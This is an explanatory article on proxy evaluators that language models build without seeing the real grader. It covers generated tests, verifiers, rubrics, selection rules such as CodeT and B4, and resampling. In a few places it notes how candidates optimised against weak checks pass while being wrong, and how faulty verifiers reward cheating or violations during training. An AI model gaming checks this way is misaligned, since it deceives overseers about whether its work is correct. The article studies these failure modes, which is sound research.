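# Evaluators that AI models build for themselves without seeing the real grader

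## What a proxy evaluator is and what its builder is allowed to see

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs, repair software and carry out multi-step office work. To check whether this work is correct, researchers usually use a grader prepared beforehand, such as a set of tests, a reference answer or a judge. A proxy evaluator is a substitute for that grader, a check or score that a model builds for one task without seeing the real grader.

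Suppose the text of a programming task asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or `None` if the list has fewer than two different values. For [5, 5, 3], the right answer is 3. Each program that a model writes in response is a candidate, a term that also covers a patch to existing software, an essay, or the finished work of an agent (a model that acts in steps, using tools). The hidden grader is a file of tests that the model never reads. It runs a candidate on lists with repeated values, negative numbers or a single element, and counts it as correct only if every output matches the stored answer.

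### The forms a proxy takes

The most direct proxy evaluator for a program is a set of generated tests, each pairing an input with the output the model expects. For the example task, a model might write [1, 2, 3] → 2, which is right but weak, since careless programs pass it too. The test [5, 5, 3] → 3 is right and also catches programs that ignore the word "distinct". The test [5, 5, 3] → 5 is wrong. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same three outcomes. It also gives a reason to hope that a model can check work it cannot reliably do, because writing a test requires the answer for only one input, which is often much easier to find than a general method.

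A proxy can also be a program that returns PASS or FAIL and stores no expected answers. In the example, it could check that the returned value occurs in the list and that exactly one distinct value in the list is larger. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this form in *VerifierBench* for agents, whose work may end in a changed database or code repository with no single expected output. They point out that a solver needs only one valid solution, whereas a verifier has to accept all of them. If the checking program above has no branch for `None`, it fails every correct candidate it runs on [4].

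Essays and advice can't be run like code, so the evaluator is usually a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model applies as judge. (A rubric for the example task might cover repeated values, short lists and readable code.) *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reproduces a prompt for having a model design such a scheme "WITHOUT reference answers". A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the model that designed the scheme writes the arithmetic formula that combines the scores. The criteria, the judge's scores and the formula can each be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examines generated rubrics as reward signals, meaning the scores a model is trained to raise.

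Agreement among a model's own answers can serve as a proxy without any written check. The model writes many programs, runs them all on the same inputs, and picks one from the largest group with matching outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reproduced such a method in *CodeT* for comparison with their own. The majority can be wrong. For example, if the task is to find the second-largest distinct value in [5, 5, 3] and most of the programs sort the list and take the second item from the top, the majority answer is 5 instead of 3. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ZeroCoder* that training on agreement may reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

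Generated tests carry a similar risk. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" while writing a program can overlook it again while writing the tests. The test [5, 5, 3] → 5 then passes the faulty program and fails the correct one. A shared error is a mistake that appears in both the candidate and the check because one model or context produced both.

### Measuring its mistakes

Suppose a model writes 100 candidates for the example task, and someone with access to the hidden grader compares its verdicts with the proxy's. The numbers here are invented.

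| | Hidden grader passes | Hidden grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Proxy fails | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 12 incorrect candidates the proxy passes are false acceptances, and the 10 correct ones it fails are false rejections. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates the proxy passes (30 of 40, or 75%). The true negative rate is the share of incorrect candidates it fails (48 of 60, or 80%). Precision is the share of passed candidates that are correct (30 of 42, or about 71%).

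*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the older statistical names. In its terms, the false positive rate is the 12 false acceptances divided by the 60 incorrect candidates (20%), and the false negative rate is the 10 false rejections divided by the 40 correct ones (25%). Youden's index is 1 minus both rates, here 0.55, which is the same as the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. The index is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

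Unlike the two rates, precision depends on how many candidates were correct to begin with. On a harder task where only 40 of 1,000 candidates are correct, a proxy with the same rates of 75% and 80% passes 30 correct candidates and 192 incorrect ones, so its precision drops to 13.5%. Someone who looked only at the candidates it passed would think the proxy was much worse, even though its two rates hadn't changed.

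A proxy's error rates also depend on the candidates it evaluates. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without reference answers whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the candidates got stronger. They also distinguish random errors, which are independent of the task and candidate once the candidate's correctness is given, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the candidate. A test suite without repeated values makes a systematic error by accepting every program that sorts the list and takes the second item. A model that keeps revising its work until it passes the suite can end up with such a program. Error rates measured on a fixed set of candidates are therefore, on their own, a poor guide to how often the proxy will be wrong about candidates that a model has optimised against it.

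In all these figures, the hidden grader's verdict counts as the truth by convention, but hidden graders have bugs too. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 hand-written Python problems, are wrong.

### Accepting and ranking

A proxy can be wrong about whether any candidate is correct and still put the best one first. Take three candidates for the example task:

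- Program A is correct.
- Program B sorts the list and returns the second item from the top, so it fails on repeated values and crashes on a list of one.
- Program C scans the list once, starts its records of the largest and second-largest values at zero, and updates the second-largest only when a new largest appears.

A model writes five tests, and the last two are wrong. The answer for [4] should be `None`, and the answer for [2, 9, 4] should be 4. A passing matrix is a table of ones and zeros that records which program passes which test.

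| | [1, 2, 3] → 2 | [5, 5, 3] → 3 | [−1, −7] → −7 | [4] → 4 | [2, 9, 4] → 2 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A rule that accepts only programs that pass every test rejects all three, so its true positive rate is zero. A rule that picks the program with the most passed tests chooses A, which is correct. Wang and colleagues measure this ability to rank programs as the chance that a correct program outscores an incorrect one. They call it "reward precision", which is different from precision as defined above.

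Counting passed tests works here because most wrong tests fail every program. A test with a wrong expected value helps a program only if the program makes the same mistake, as [2, 9, 4] → 2 helps C. Two more tests with that mistake, such as [3, 8, 6] → 3 and [1, 7, 5] → 1, would put C ahead 4 to 3. Wang and colleagues expect the method to fail when many of the generated tests are wrong, when the task is ambiguous, or when programs can return only two values. In the last case, each input has only one wrong answer, so a wrong test and a wrong program easily match.

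A proxy evaluator can end up rejecting every candidate. For example, if the model's checking program misspells the name of the function it calls, every candidate crashes and gets FAIL. The true negative rate is then 100%, but the true positive rate is 0% and Youden's index is 0. Yin and colleagues call such a check "all-reject". It is useless for choosing a candidate, and also for the common training methods that compare each attempt with others at the same task, since the model can't learn from attempts that all get the same reward.

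The ability an evaluator needs depends on its use. Picking one program out of fifty requires only a good ranking. Deciding whether to stop working, or whether to add a solution to a training set, requires judging a single candidate. In those cases a false acceptance does harm even if the evaluator would have scored a better candidate higher.

### Five degrees of access

Papers on self-built evaluators often describe their methods as working "without ground truth", but the phrase means quite different things in different papers. The papers fall into five levels, based on how much the builder can see.

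(a) The builder sees only the task text and the environment, meaning the files and tools available to anyone solving the task. Yin and colleagues' benchmark works this way. The task text can still vary in how much it reveals, because it often includes worked examples. In CodeT, Chen and colleagues remove these so that the model sees no real tests.

(b) The builder may also consult public documents. In *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches manuals, code repositories, papers and web pages for facts to base its tests on. *OpenSkill* defines supervision as any dependence on the hidden tests, so reading the task does not count as supervision.

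(c) The builder occasionally learns whether a candidate passed the hidden grader, but not why. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes its verifier as working "without access to ground-truth test content". That is accurate, but the procedure consults the hidden grader up to five times and passes on the pass-or-fail verdict.

(d) The builder has a handful of labels, which are known verdicts for particular candidates or tasks. One version of ZeroCoder uses as few as 10 labelled problems to adjust its rule for selecting programs.

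(e) The builder has full labels during training. Wang and colleagues train a model to write both programs and tests "without any ground-truth code as supervision", meaning without reference programs. Every training task still comes with trusted tests, which are used to score the model's programs, and those programs are then used to score its generated tests.

The wording hides real differences in what the builder sees. Fan and colleagues' title includes the phrase "Without Ground-Truth Supervision", but the paper reports both a label-free method, at degree (a), and the version with 10 labelled problems. Even a single bit from the hidden grader can matter. If a program passes all of the model's own tests and then fails the hidden grader, that bit shows that the tests missed something. A builder at degree (a) cannot find this out, so a good result at degree (c) is weak evidence for what would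 happen at degree (a).

### Where the idea came from, and why it matters now

Software engineers faced the underlying problem long before language models. A test needs an input and a source for the correct outcome, which they call a test oracle. *TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) divides a test into a prefix, which brings the program into some state, and an oracle, the condition that should then hold. Automatic tools could generate prefixes, but they had no information about what the developer intended. Some of them, such as the Java tool EvoSuite, ran the existing program and recorded its behaviour as the expected result, so the test treated any bug in that behaviour as correct. In one of the paper's examples, a stack's "pop" operation does nothing, and the generated test asserts that the stack still holds an item after one push and one pop. The same procedure run on program B would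 record [5, 5, 3] → 5. TOGA avoids this by ranking likely assertions with a neural network that does not rely on the program's implementation.

CodeT used generated tests for another purpose, to choose among programs. On HumanEval, a single attempt by one version of Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, was correct 33.5% of the time, while for 77.4% of the problems at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Better selection could close part of this gap, so Chen and colleagues had the same model write both programs and tests, and picked a program by a rule that rewards agreement between the two. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B^4*, then asked what the best possible rule would be when the programs and tests are both only plausible, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reversed CodeT's rule to filter out bad tests.

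Such checks matter more now because they are used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so every task needs a way to assign the reward. According to *AutoGym* (2026), progress in training agents depends less and less on the learning algorithm and increasingly on environments, which supply the tasks and rewards and are still expensive to build. One response is to have models build the environments. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote its own tasks and was then trained on them. Each task came with a verification function, plus a solution and failure cases to test that function. In *LegoEnv* (2026), the verifier used to screen generated environments for the collection is later used, unchanged, to assign the reward.

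The practice has reached large laboratories. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes each training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. It writes that its model is beginning to construct such tasks itself, though the ability "remains far from perfect". For coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a repository and decides what to check, and another writes the test code. Several more agents attempt the task, and another inspects it for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the checks and the task description. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains it observed at this stage of training to improvements in synthesised data and environments.

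Researchers withhold a benchmark's grader so that they can measure the proxy against it. A task that a model has just invented has no hidden grader unless somebody builds one separately. Without one, if the proxy accepts a solution it should have rejected, that solution enters training as a success. Yin and colleagues warn that a faulty verifier can reward the same violation repeatedly.

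## Probability models of choosing a program with unreliable tests

A passing matrix does not show which programs or tests are right. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a probability model to find the best rule for choosing a program from such a matrix. The model has N programs and M tests. It assumes that at least one program is correct and that a rule can use only the matrix, not the code or the tests themselves.

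The model has four unknown probabilities. Chen and colleagues chose the values in the last column as defaults for their simulations after measuring CodeGen, an early open model for writing code, on HumanEval.

| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| θ_x | chance that a program is correct | 0.2 |
| θ_y | chance that a test is correct | 0.3 |
| θ_1 | chance that a wrong program passes a correct test | 0.4 |
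| θ_0 | chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test | 0.1 |

Correct programs need no such probability, because the model assumes that they pass every correct test and fail every wrong one.

### One matrix, two rules

The paper's example has four programs and five tests for the task of adding two numbers. Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and Tests 4 and 5 are wrong.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Tests passed | Group size × tests passed |
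|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The MaxPass rule picks the program that passes the most tests. Here that is Program 3, which is wrong but happens to pass both wrong tests. CodeT's rule groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The groups score 6, 4 and 2, so CodeT picks the correct pair. The idea is that correct programs all behave alike, while wrong programs tend to fail in different ways.

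Now suppose that Program 4 makes the same mistake as Program 3, so both rows are 01111. Their group scores 2 × 4 = 8, and CodeT picks it over the correct pair. From the matrix alone, this looks like a good choice, because the two programs agree and pass four of the five tests.

### When counting passes works

Take one correct program, one wrong program and one newly generated test. The correct program gains a point on the wrong one if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability θ_y(1 − θ_1). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − θ_y)θ_0. In all other cases the two programs tie. The correct program's expected lead per test is therefore

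μ = θ_y(1 − θ_1) − (1 − θ_y)θ_0

Counting passes favours the correct program when μ is positive, that is, when θ_y(1 − θ_1) exceeds (1 − θ_y)θ_0. With the default values, μ is 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11, even though 70% of the tests are wrong. With the same θ_1 and θ_0, counting favours the correct program whenever more than one test in seven is correct.

If wrong programs pass wrong tests more often, the ranking can reverse. Raising θ_0 from 0.1 to 0.3 changes μ to −0.03. When the tests are independent, the correct program's lead after m tests is about mμ, while the random variation around it grows only with the square root of m. More tests therefore make the outcome more certain, favoring the correct program if μ is positive and the wrong one if μ is negative. The table gives the chance that the correct program beats one wrong program, with ties settled by a coin flip.

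| Number of tests | θ_0 = 0.1 (μ = 0.11) | θ_0 = 0.3 (μ = −0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 6% |

The tests are 30% accurate in both columns.

Wang and colleagues derive the same condition for reward precision, their measure of ranking. They prove that, as the number of tests m grows, reward precision tends to 1 if μ is positive, to 0 if μ is negative and to one half if μ is zero. They also show that reward precision is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8) when μ is positive. This bound is very conservative. At μ = 0.11, almost 2,000 tests are needed to guarantee a reward precision of 95%, whereas about 60 would be enough to reach it if the model's assumptions held.

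The bound depends on μ squared, so doubling μ cuts the number of tests needed to a quarter. Wang and colleagues therefore use an estimate of μ as the reward when they train a model to write tests. If a test passes every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it catches. If it fails even one correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it lets through. Training with a simpler reward, based only on whether the correct programs passed, gave a θ_1 of 42.2% and a θ_0 of 14.7%. The reward based on μ gave 36.5% and 9.1%, which, by the ranking condition, lowers the share of tests that must be correct from about 20% to about 13%.

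Chen and colleagues state a theorem that MaxPass's accuracy approaches 1 as the number of correct tests grows, provided that wrong programs fail at least some correct tests. The theorem holds the number of wrong tests fixed, but a model asked for more tests will write both kinds. The formula behind the theorem contains the same comparison as μ: the number of correct tests times (1 − θ_1) has to exceed the number of wrong tests times θ_0.

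θ_1 and θ_0 describe wrong programs in general, but MaxPass has to rank the correct program above every wrong one. For its guarantee, *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) therefore requires that the tests detect even the hardest-to-detect wrong program at a rate higher than their own error rate. With the default values above, any wrong program that passes more than about 26% of the wrong tests will overtake the correct ones once there are enough tests. One program that shares the tests' mistake can do this even if no other wrong program does.

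The same paper suggests handling dependent tests by counting them as a smaller number of independent ones. This works for tests that merely resemble each other, but not when the model has misread the task. In that case μ can be negative for the task, and each new test based on the same misreading adds to the wrong program's lead. If μ is negative on 15% of tasks, accuracy approaches 85% as the model writes more tests.

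*ACES* (2026) treats each test as a noisy annotator and requires only that tests beat random guessing on average. It borrows from the theory of school exams, where an item is good if strong students pass it more often than weak ones. Exam theory needs an outside measure of which students are strong. *ACES* instead leaves out one test at a time and checks how well that test agrees with the ranking of programs from the other tests. If most tests share an error, though, this check will favour those tests.

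### Adding programs instead of tests

Extra programs make MaxPass less reliable. Suppose that, for a fixed set of tests, each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing at least as many tests as the correct programs do. With 8 independent wrong programs, the chance that none does is 66%. With 80, it is below 2%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with the tests fixed, the accuracy of MaxPass falls to zero as wrong programs accumulate. If μ is positive, extra tests can make up for this, and the number of tests only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of programs.

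CodeT benefits from extra programs, as long as enough are correct. When N is large, the correct group holds roughly a share θ_x of all programs, and each wrong pattern of passes has its own share. CodeT succeeds if θ_x times the number of correct tests is larger than each wrong pattern's share times the number of tests it passes. With five tests, three of them correct, and θ_1 = 0.4 and θ_0 = 0.1, the strongest wrong pattern passes two of the correct tests and neither of the wrong ones. A given pattern like this appears in about 7.8% of wrong programs (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9), so CodeT needs only about 5% of all programs to be correct. As the number of programs grows, its chance of error goes to zero above that threshold and to one below it.

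The threshold is so low because independent mistakes scatter wrong programs over many small groups. If a share s of the programs makes the same mistake and passes four of the five tests, as in the altered example, CodeT picks these wrong programs when 4s exceeds 3θ_x. With 20% of programs correct, this happens if slightly more than 15% share the mistake. Writing more programs then makes the wrong choice more certain.

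Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 20,000 repetitions per setting, and the results matched their theorems. CodeT improved with more programs, while MaxPass got worse with more programs and better with more tests. They drew the data from their own model, which assumes independent mistakes, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real programs and tests behave this way.

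### B4's Bayesian rule

The B4 rule is derived from Bayes' theorem, whereas MaxPass and CodeT are rules of thumb. A hypothesis labels every program and test "correct" or "wrong", and the goal is to find the most probable hypothesis given the matrix. Four programs and five tests allow 512 hypotheses, but most are impossible, because a correct program must pass every correct test and fail every wrong one, so all correct programs must have identical rows. Chen and colleagues also give programs with identical rows the same verdict, which leaves one hypothesis for each group of such programs, or three in the example.

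Take the hypothesis that Programs 1 and 2 and Tests 1 to 3 are correct and everything else is wrong. Under this hypothesis:

- wrong programs pass correct tests in 3 of 6 cases
- wrong programs pass wrong tests in 3 of 4 cases
- 2 of 4 programs are correct
- 3 of 5 tests are correct

If the four probabilities θ_1, θ_0, θ_x and θ_y were known, it would be easy to calculate how likely these results are. Since they are unknown, B4 averages over all their possible values and gives more weight to those that seem plausible beforehand. The weights are called a prior. Chen and colleagues use Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for probabilities, which turn each average into a Beta function. For whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. The score multiplies four of these functions, which is where the name B4 comes from:

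B(n_1 + 1, w_1 − n_1 + 1) × B(n_0 + 1, w_0 − n_0 + β) × B(n_x + α, N − n_x + 1) × B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1)

Here n_1 of w_1 and n_0 of w_0 are the two pass counts for wrong programs (3 of 6 and 3 of 4 above), n_x is the number of correct programs, and n_y is the number of correct tests. With α = β = 10, the three groups in the original example score 1.20 × 10⁻¹², 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵, so B4 picks the correct pair, which scores about ten times higher than the next group. In the altered example, where Programs 3 and 4 share an error, the wrong pair scores highest, by a factor of about 16.

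The numbers α and β express the prior beliefs. A large β expresses the belief that wrong programs almost never pass wrong tests. Chen and colleagues checked this belief with five models on HumanEval and found that θ_0 was close to zero for most problems. They found no clear pattern for θ_1, so they treat all its values as equally likely.

A large α favours hypotheses in which many programs and tests are correct, which makes the rule behave more like CodeT. The experiments on real programs mostly used α = 1,000, which is hard to defend as a literal belief because it amounts to expecting 99.9% of both programs and tests to be correct, while the defaults based on CodeGen were 20% and 30%. In practice, α is a way to reward large groups. Raising it helped on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, but hurt on APPS, which includes harder competition problems.

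Chen and colleagues also write that a model that often misreads problems, and so has a higher θ_0, needs a larger β. By their formula, β should be smaller, since a larger β brings the expected θ_0 closer to zero.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

B4 assumes that all correct programs pass the same tests. If a task doesn't specify the order of a returned list, correct programs can return it in different orders, and a test that expects one order passes only some of them. Incomplete hidden tests cause a similar problem, because some faulty programs pass them and count as correct.

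Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, looked for such cases in 1,345 stored matrices. Of these, 571 contained at least one program that passed all the held-out tests. In 156 of those 571, at least two such programs had different results on the generated tests, so the assumption appeared to fail in at least 27% of the matrices where it could be checked. The archive held results for only one to eight held-out tests per problem, so some of the programs that passed may still be wrong.

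Correct programs also sometimes pass wrong tests. *BACE* (2026) allows for this by including the probability f of such a "false pass". A wrong test then puts the correct program θ_0 − f points behind an incorrect one on average, instead of θ_0, and the ranking condition becomes θ_y(1 − θ_1) > (1 − θ_y)(θ_0 − f). False passes therefore make counting somewhat safer than the B4 model suggests. But they are a problem for B4 itself because they can give two correct programs different rows, and B4 rules out any hypothesis in which that happens.

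Another assumption is that the correctness of programs is independent of the correctness of tests. This fails if the AI model sees the tests while it writes the program. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026), repeated revision gave the best results when the model wrote the tests first and then a program to match them. The method that gives the best results can therefore make the tests less independent as evidence that the program is correct.

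The most important assumption is that a test result depends only on whether the program and the test are correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two wrong programs with similar structure and errors may pass and fail the same tests, and they leave this dependence to future work. They also acknowledge that misreading a problem can lead to shared errors in programs and tests, a dependence that controlled experiments have since measured. When programs and tests share errors, θ_0 is no longer small, and B4's prior pushes the choice in the wrong direction.

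### Exact calculation changes almost nothing

B4 simplifies the Bayesian calculation by treating each group as entirely correct or entirely wrong, and by looking for the most probable complete hypothesis instead of the program most likely to be correct. A more exact calculation might choose better programs.

Cai calculated the exact probability for each program. In a group of k programs, one program can be correct alone or together with any selection of the other k − 1, and the exact calculation adds up all these cases. This can change which program is chosen, as with four programs whose rows are 00, 01, 01 and 11 and whose priors are all uniform. B4 gives 1/6300 to each of the single programs (00 and 11) and 1/6480 to the pair, so it picks one of the single programs. Adding the cases in which only one member of the pair is correct raises each member to about 1/4713, so the exact calculation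 picks from the pair.

The difference hardly ever mattered on real matrices. Cai first used 807 matrices from software repair tasks and short programming tasks, each with three default settings of B4's priors. None of the 2,421 comparisons led to a different choice. In 606 of the comparisons, all the programs had identical rows, so there was nothing to choose between. Cai then used a second archive from CoSPlay, a system that refines programs and tests together, and fixed the analysis plan before looking at the archive's results. None of those 4,035 comparisons changed the choice either.

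Weaker priors did allow some changes. Across the 80 prior settings Cai tried, exact calculation changed 67 of 64,560 choices in the first archive and 85 of 107,600 in the second. Of these 152 changes, 13 raised the chance of picking a correct program, 24 lowered it and 115 made no difference. In one case, B4 selected a program that passed all 15 tests, while the exact calculation selected a group of 12 programs that each passed only one. All 16 programs in that matrix failed at least one held-out test.

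With the default form of the priors, the exact calculation can raise the logarithm of a group's score by at most N²/(4(α + 1)). With α = 1,000, that is about 0.025 for N = 10 programs and 2.5 for N = 100, usually too little to overcome the gap between the best group and the next. This explains the default results, which apply to B4 with strong priors and don't show that exact calculation is useless in every model.

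A user of B4 can improve its results by changing the priors, as ZeroCoder does with its 10 labelled problems during training, or by collecting better evidence. Better candidate programs may matter more than both. In 774 of the 1,345 matrices from the second archive (58%), no program passed the held-out tests, so no selection rule could have succeeded.

### Partial agreement

Menet and colleagues change how a rule scores the evidence, instead of calculating B4's score more exactly. They observe that a program's correctness can be estimated either from the share of the model's programs that behave the same way or from the share of the model's test suites that the program passes. They call a model "code-test calibrated" if the two probabilities that these shares estimate are equal. MaxPass uses the tests, MBR-exec uses agreement between programs, and CodeT multiplies the two.

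In experiments with Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, MaxPass consistently did better than MBR-exec. Menet and colleagues conclude that current models are not calibrated in this sense, and that tests are the better guide for choosing a program when they give only pass or fail results.

They also distinguish hard scores, which count a suite only if the program passes all of it, from soft scores, which give credit for the share of tests passed. The same choice arises when comparing two programs. If two programs agree on 80% of tests on average, the chance that they agree on every test in ten independent suites is at most 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so a score that requires complete agreement will be zero at least 89% of the time. Menet and colleagues prove that the soft measure of similarity has a signal-to-noise ratio at least m² times as high as the hard measure, where m is the number of suites.

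This theorem has less bearing on choosing programs than it seems to. Menet and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as a score's squared average divided by its variance. A score that gives every program the same value has no variance, so it would beat every other score by this measure but be useless for choosing. In the paper's measurements with Qwen3, soft MaxPass scores tended to pick correct programs more often than hard ones, although the hard scores correlated slightly better with correctness. Menet and colleagues attribute this to the soft scores' lower noise, but ties may also contribute, since hard scores take few distinct values.

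Soft MaxPass, which is close to simply counting passed tests, also did about as well as B4 or slightly better. With ten programs and ten suites per task, it picked a correct program on 35.4% of the tasks in BigCodeBenchHard (difficult Python tasks that use many libraries), compared with 33.2% for B4. On a set of quantum programming tasks, Soft MaxPass scored 63.2% and B4 60.6%, and on LeetCode puzzles both scored about 25%.

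Chen and colleagues had found that B4 performed much better than plain counting, but they used older models and 50 or 100 programs per task. One possible reason for the difference is that, by their theorem, counting performs worst when there are many wrong programs. The newer model may also write better tests.

### Errors that no rule can detect

Some errors cannot be detected by any rule that uses only the matrix. Cai shows this with two situations that produce exactly the same kind of data, each with two tests and a large number of programs. The figures here are one case of the construction.

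| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| The two tests | both correct | both wrong |
| Correct programs | 96% | about 1% |
| Chance that a wrong program passes a given test | 50% | about 99% |
| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs that pass only the first test | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass only the second test | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass neither test | 1% | 1% |

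The right choice is a program that passes both tests in situation A and one that passes neither in situation B. Since the matrices look the same, a rule that almost always succeeds in A almost always fails in B, and no rule can guarantee a success rate above about 49.5% in both. Situation B is an extreme case of shared error, where nearly all programs have the same fault and the tests accept it. B4's default priors give such a case an extremely low probability. This assumption about the model that wrote the code may often be reasonable, but the matrix provides no evidence for it.

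### Ambiguous task descriptions

Telling A from B requires information from outside the matrix, and the obvious source is the task description. Menet and colleagues analyse how far an unclear description limits a model that repeatedly tests and revises its own work. They split the true reward into the pass rate on the model's own tests, which the model can observe, and a hidden correction, which is the difference between that pass rate and the real verdict. Running more tests gives the model information about the pass rate but not about the correction.

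Their theorem bounds the total loss over T rounds compared with the best solution. One part of the bound grows with the square root of T, so its contribution per round shrinks as the model learns. The other part is T × Δ, where Δ is a loss per round that more testing can't remove, which they call the irreducible regret.

The proof requires the observable reward and the hidden correction to be independent. This can't be strictly true, because the correction can only be 0 or −1 if a program passes all the model's tests, and can only be 0 or 1 if it passes none. The theorem also treats the model as an idealised Bayesian decision-maker. Menet and colleagues advise reading the theorem as a qualitative description, not a guarantee.

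To estimate Δ, they let Qwen3-235B revise its work for ten rounds, once with feedback from the hidden tests and once with feedback from tests it wrote itself. The gap in final accuracy was 30.7 percentage points on BigCodeBenchHard, 16.1 on the quantum programming tasks and about zero on the LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include worked examples. In a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, MiniMax-M2.7 had a gap of 5.3 points.

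These gaps reflect the quality of a model's tests as well as the ambiguity of the task, because a model that writes poor tests will do worse with its own feedback even when the task is clear. Given the same descriptions as Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved with feedback from the hidden tests but hardly at all with feedback from their own.

Menet and colleagues clarified each quantum programming task by having Gemini 3 Pro add a description of the hidden test, with input and output examples where the test contained them. The improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. Some of that gain may come from information about the hidden grader that a model building its own evaluator would not normally have.

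They also propose a way to estimate Δ without hidden tests, so that a system could ask the user for clarification when a task is too vague. The estimate measures how often the model's latest programs behave differently from each other. It was 27.1 points on BigCodeBenchHard and 11.7 on the quantum tasks, both lower than the gaps measured with the hidden tests. It can't detect a misreading of the task that the model repeats every time, because the resulting programs all agree.

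## Why false acceptances limit repeated sampling

MaxPass, CodeT and B4 choose from an existing set of programs. Resampling is simpler: it draws one candidate at a time and stops as soon as the proxy accepts one. With enough attempts, even a weak solver should eventually produce a correct candidate, but each attempt also adds a chance that the proxy accepts a wrong one.

Let p be the solver's success rate on a task, TPR the proxy's true positive rate, and FPR its false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong candidates that it passes. An attempt produces an accepted correct candidate with probability p × TPR and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p) × FPR. Otherwise the proxy rejects the candidate and the solver tries again. The accuracy of the accepted candidate is therefore

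p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose the proxy has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If the solver succeeds 20% of the time, the accuracy of accepted answers is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.04), or about 78%. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the accuracy is 0.007/(0.007 + 0.0495), or about 12%.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that the proxy accepts a candidate, but the accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct.

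| Solver's success rate | Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct candidate | Ends with a wrong candidate | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 14% | 4% | 82% |
| 20% | 10 | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| 20% | 100 | 78% | 22% | under 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 10 | 5% | 39% | 56% |
| 1% | 100 | 12% | 87% | under 1% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same percentages hold if a system draws all the candidates first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random.

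Harder tasks need a much stricter proxy. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds that a candidate is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 14 here. At a success rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so reaching 90% accuracy takes a ratio of 891. With a TPR of 0.7, the proxy could pass only about one in every 1,270 wrong candidates.

Running the same tests again does not catch more wrong programs. A false positive rate (FPR) of 5% means that the tests miss the bugs in 5% of the wrong programs this solver writes, and those programs pass every time.

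### The cost of false rejections

If a proxy never accepts a wrong candidate, its false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. At a success rate of 20%, halving the TPR from 0.7 to 0.35 raises the average number of attempts from about 7 to about 14, and every accepted candidate is still correct. With an FPR of 0.05, the same change also lowers the share of accepted candidates that are correct, from 78% to 64%, because wrong candidates get more chances to pass before a correct one does.

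False acceptances are usually a more serious problem than false rejections. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks, using past results to decide which tasks to try again. The gain from this approach persisted at a false rejection rate of 20% but almost disappeared at a false acceptance rate of 5%.

False rejections matter when there are no further attempts. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per issue, submitting only the patches that the judge scored above 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

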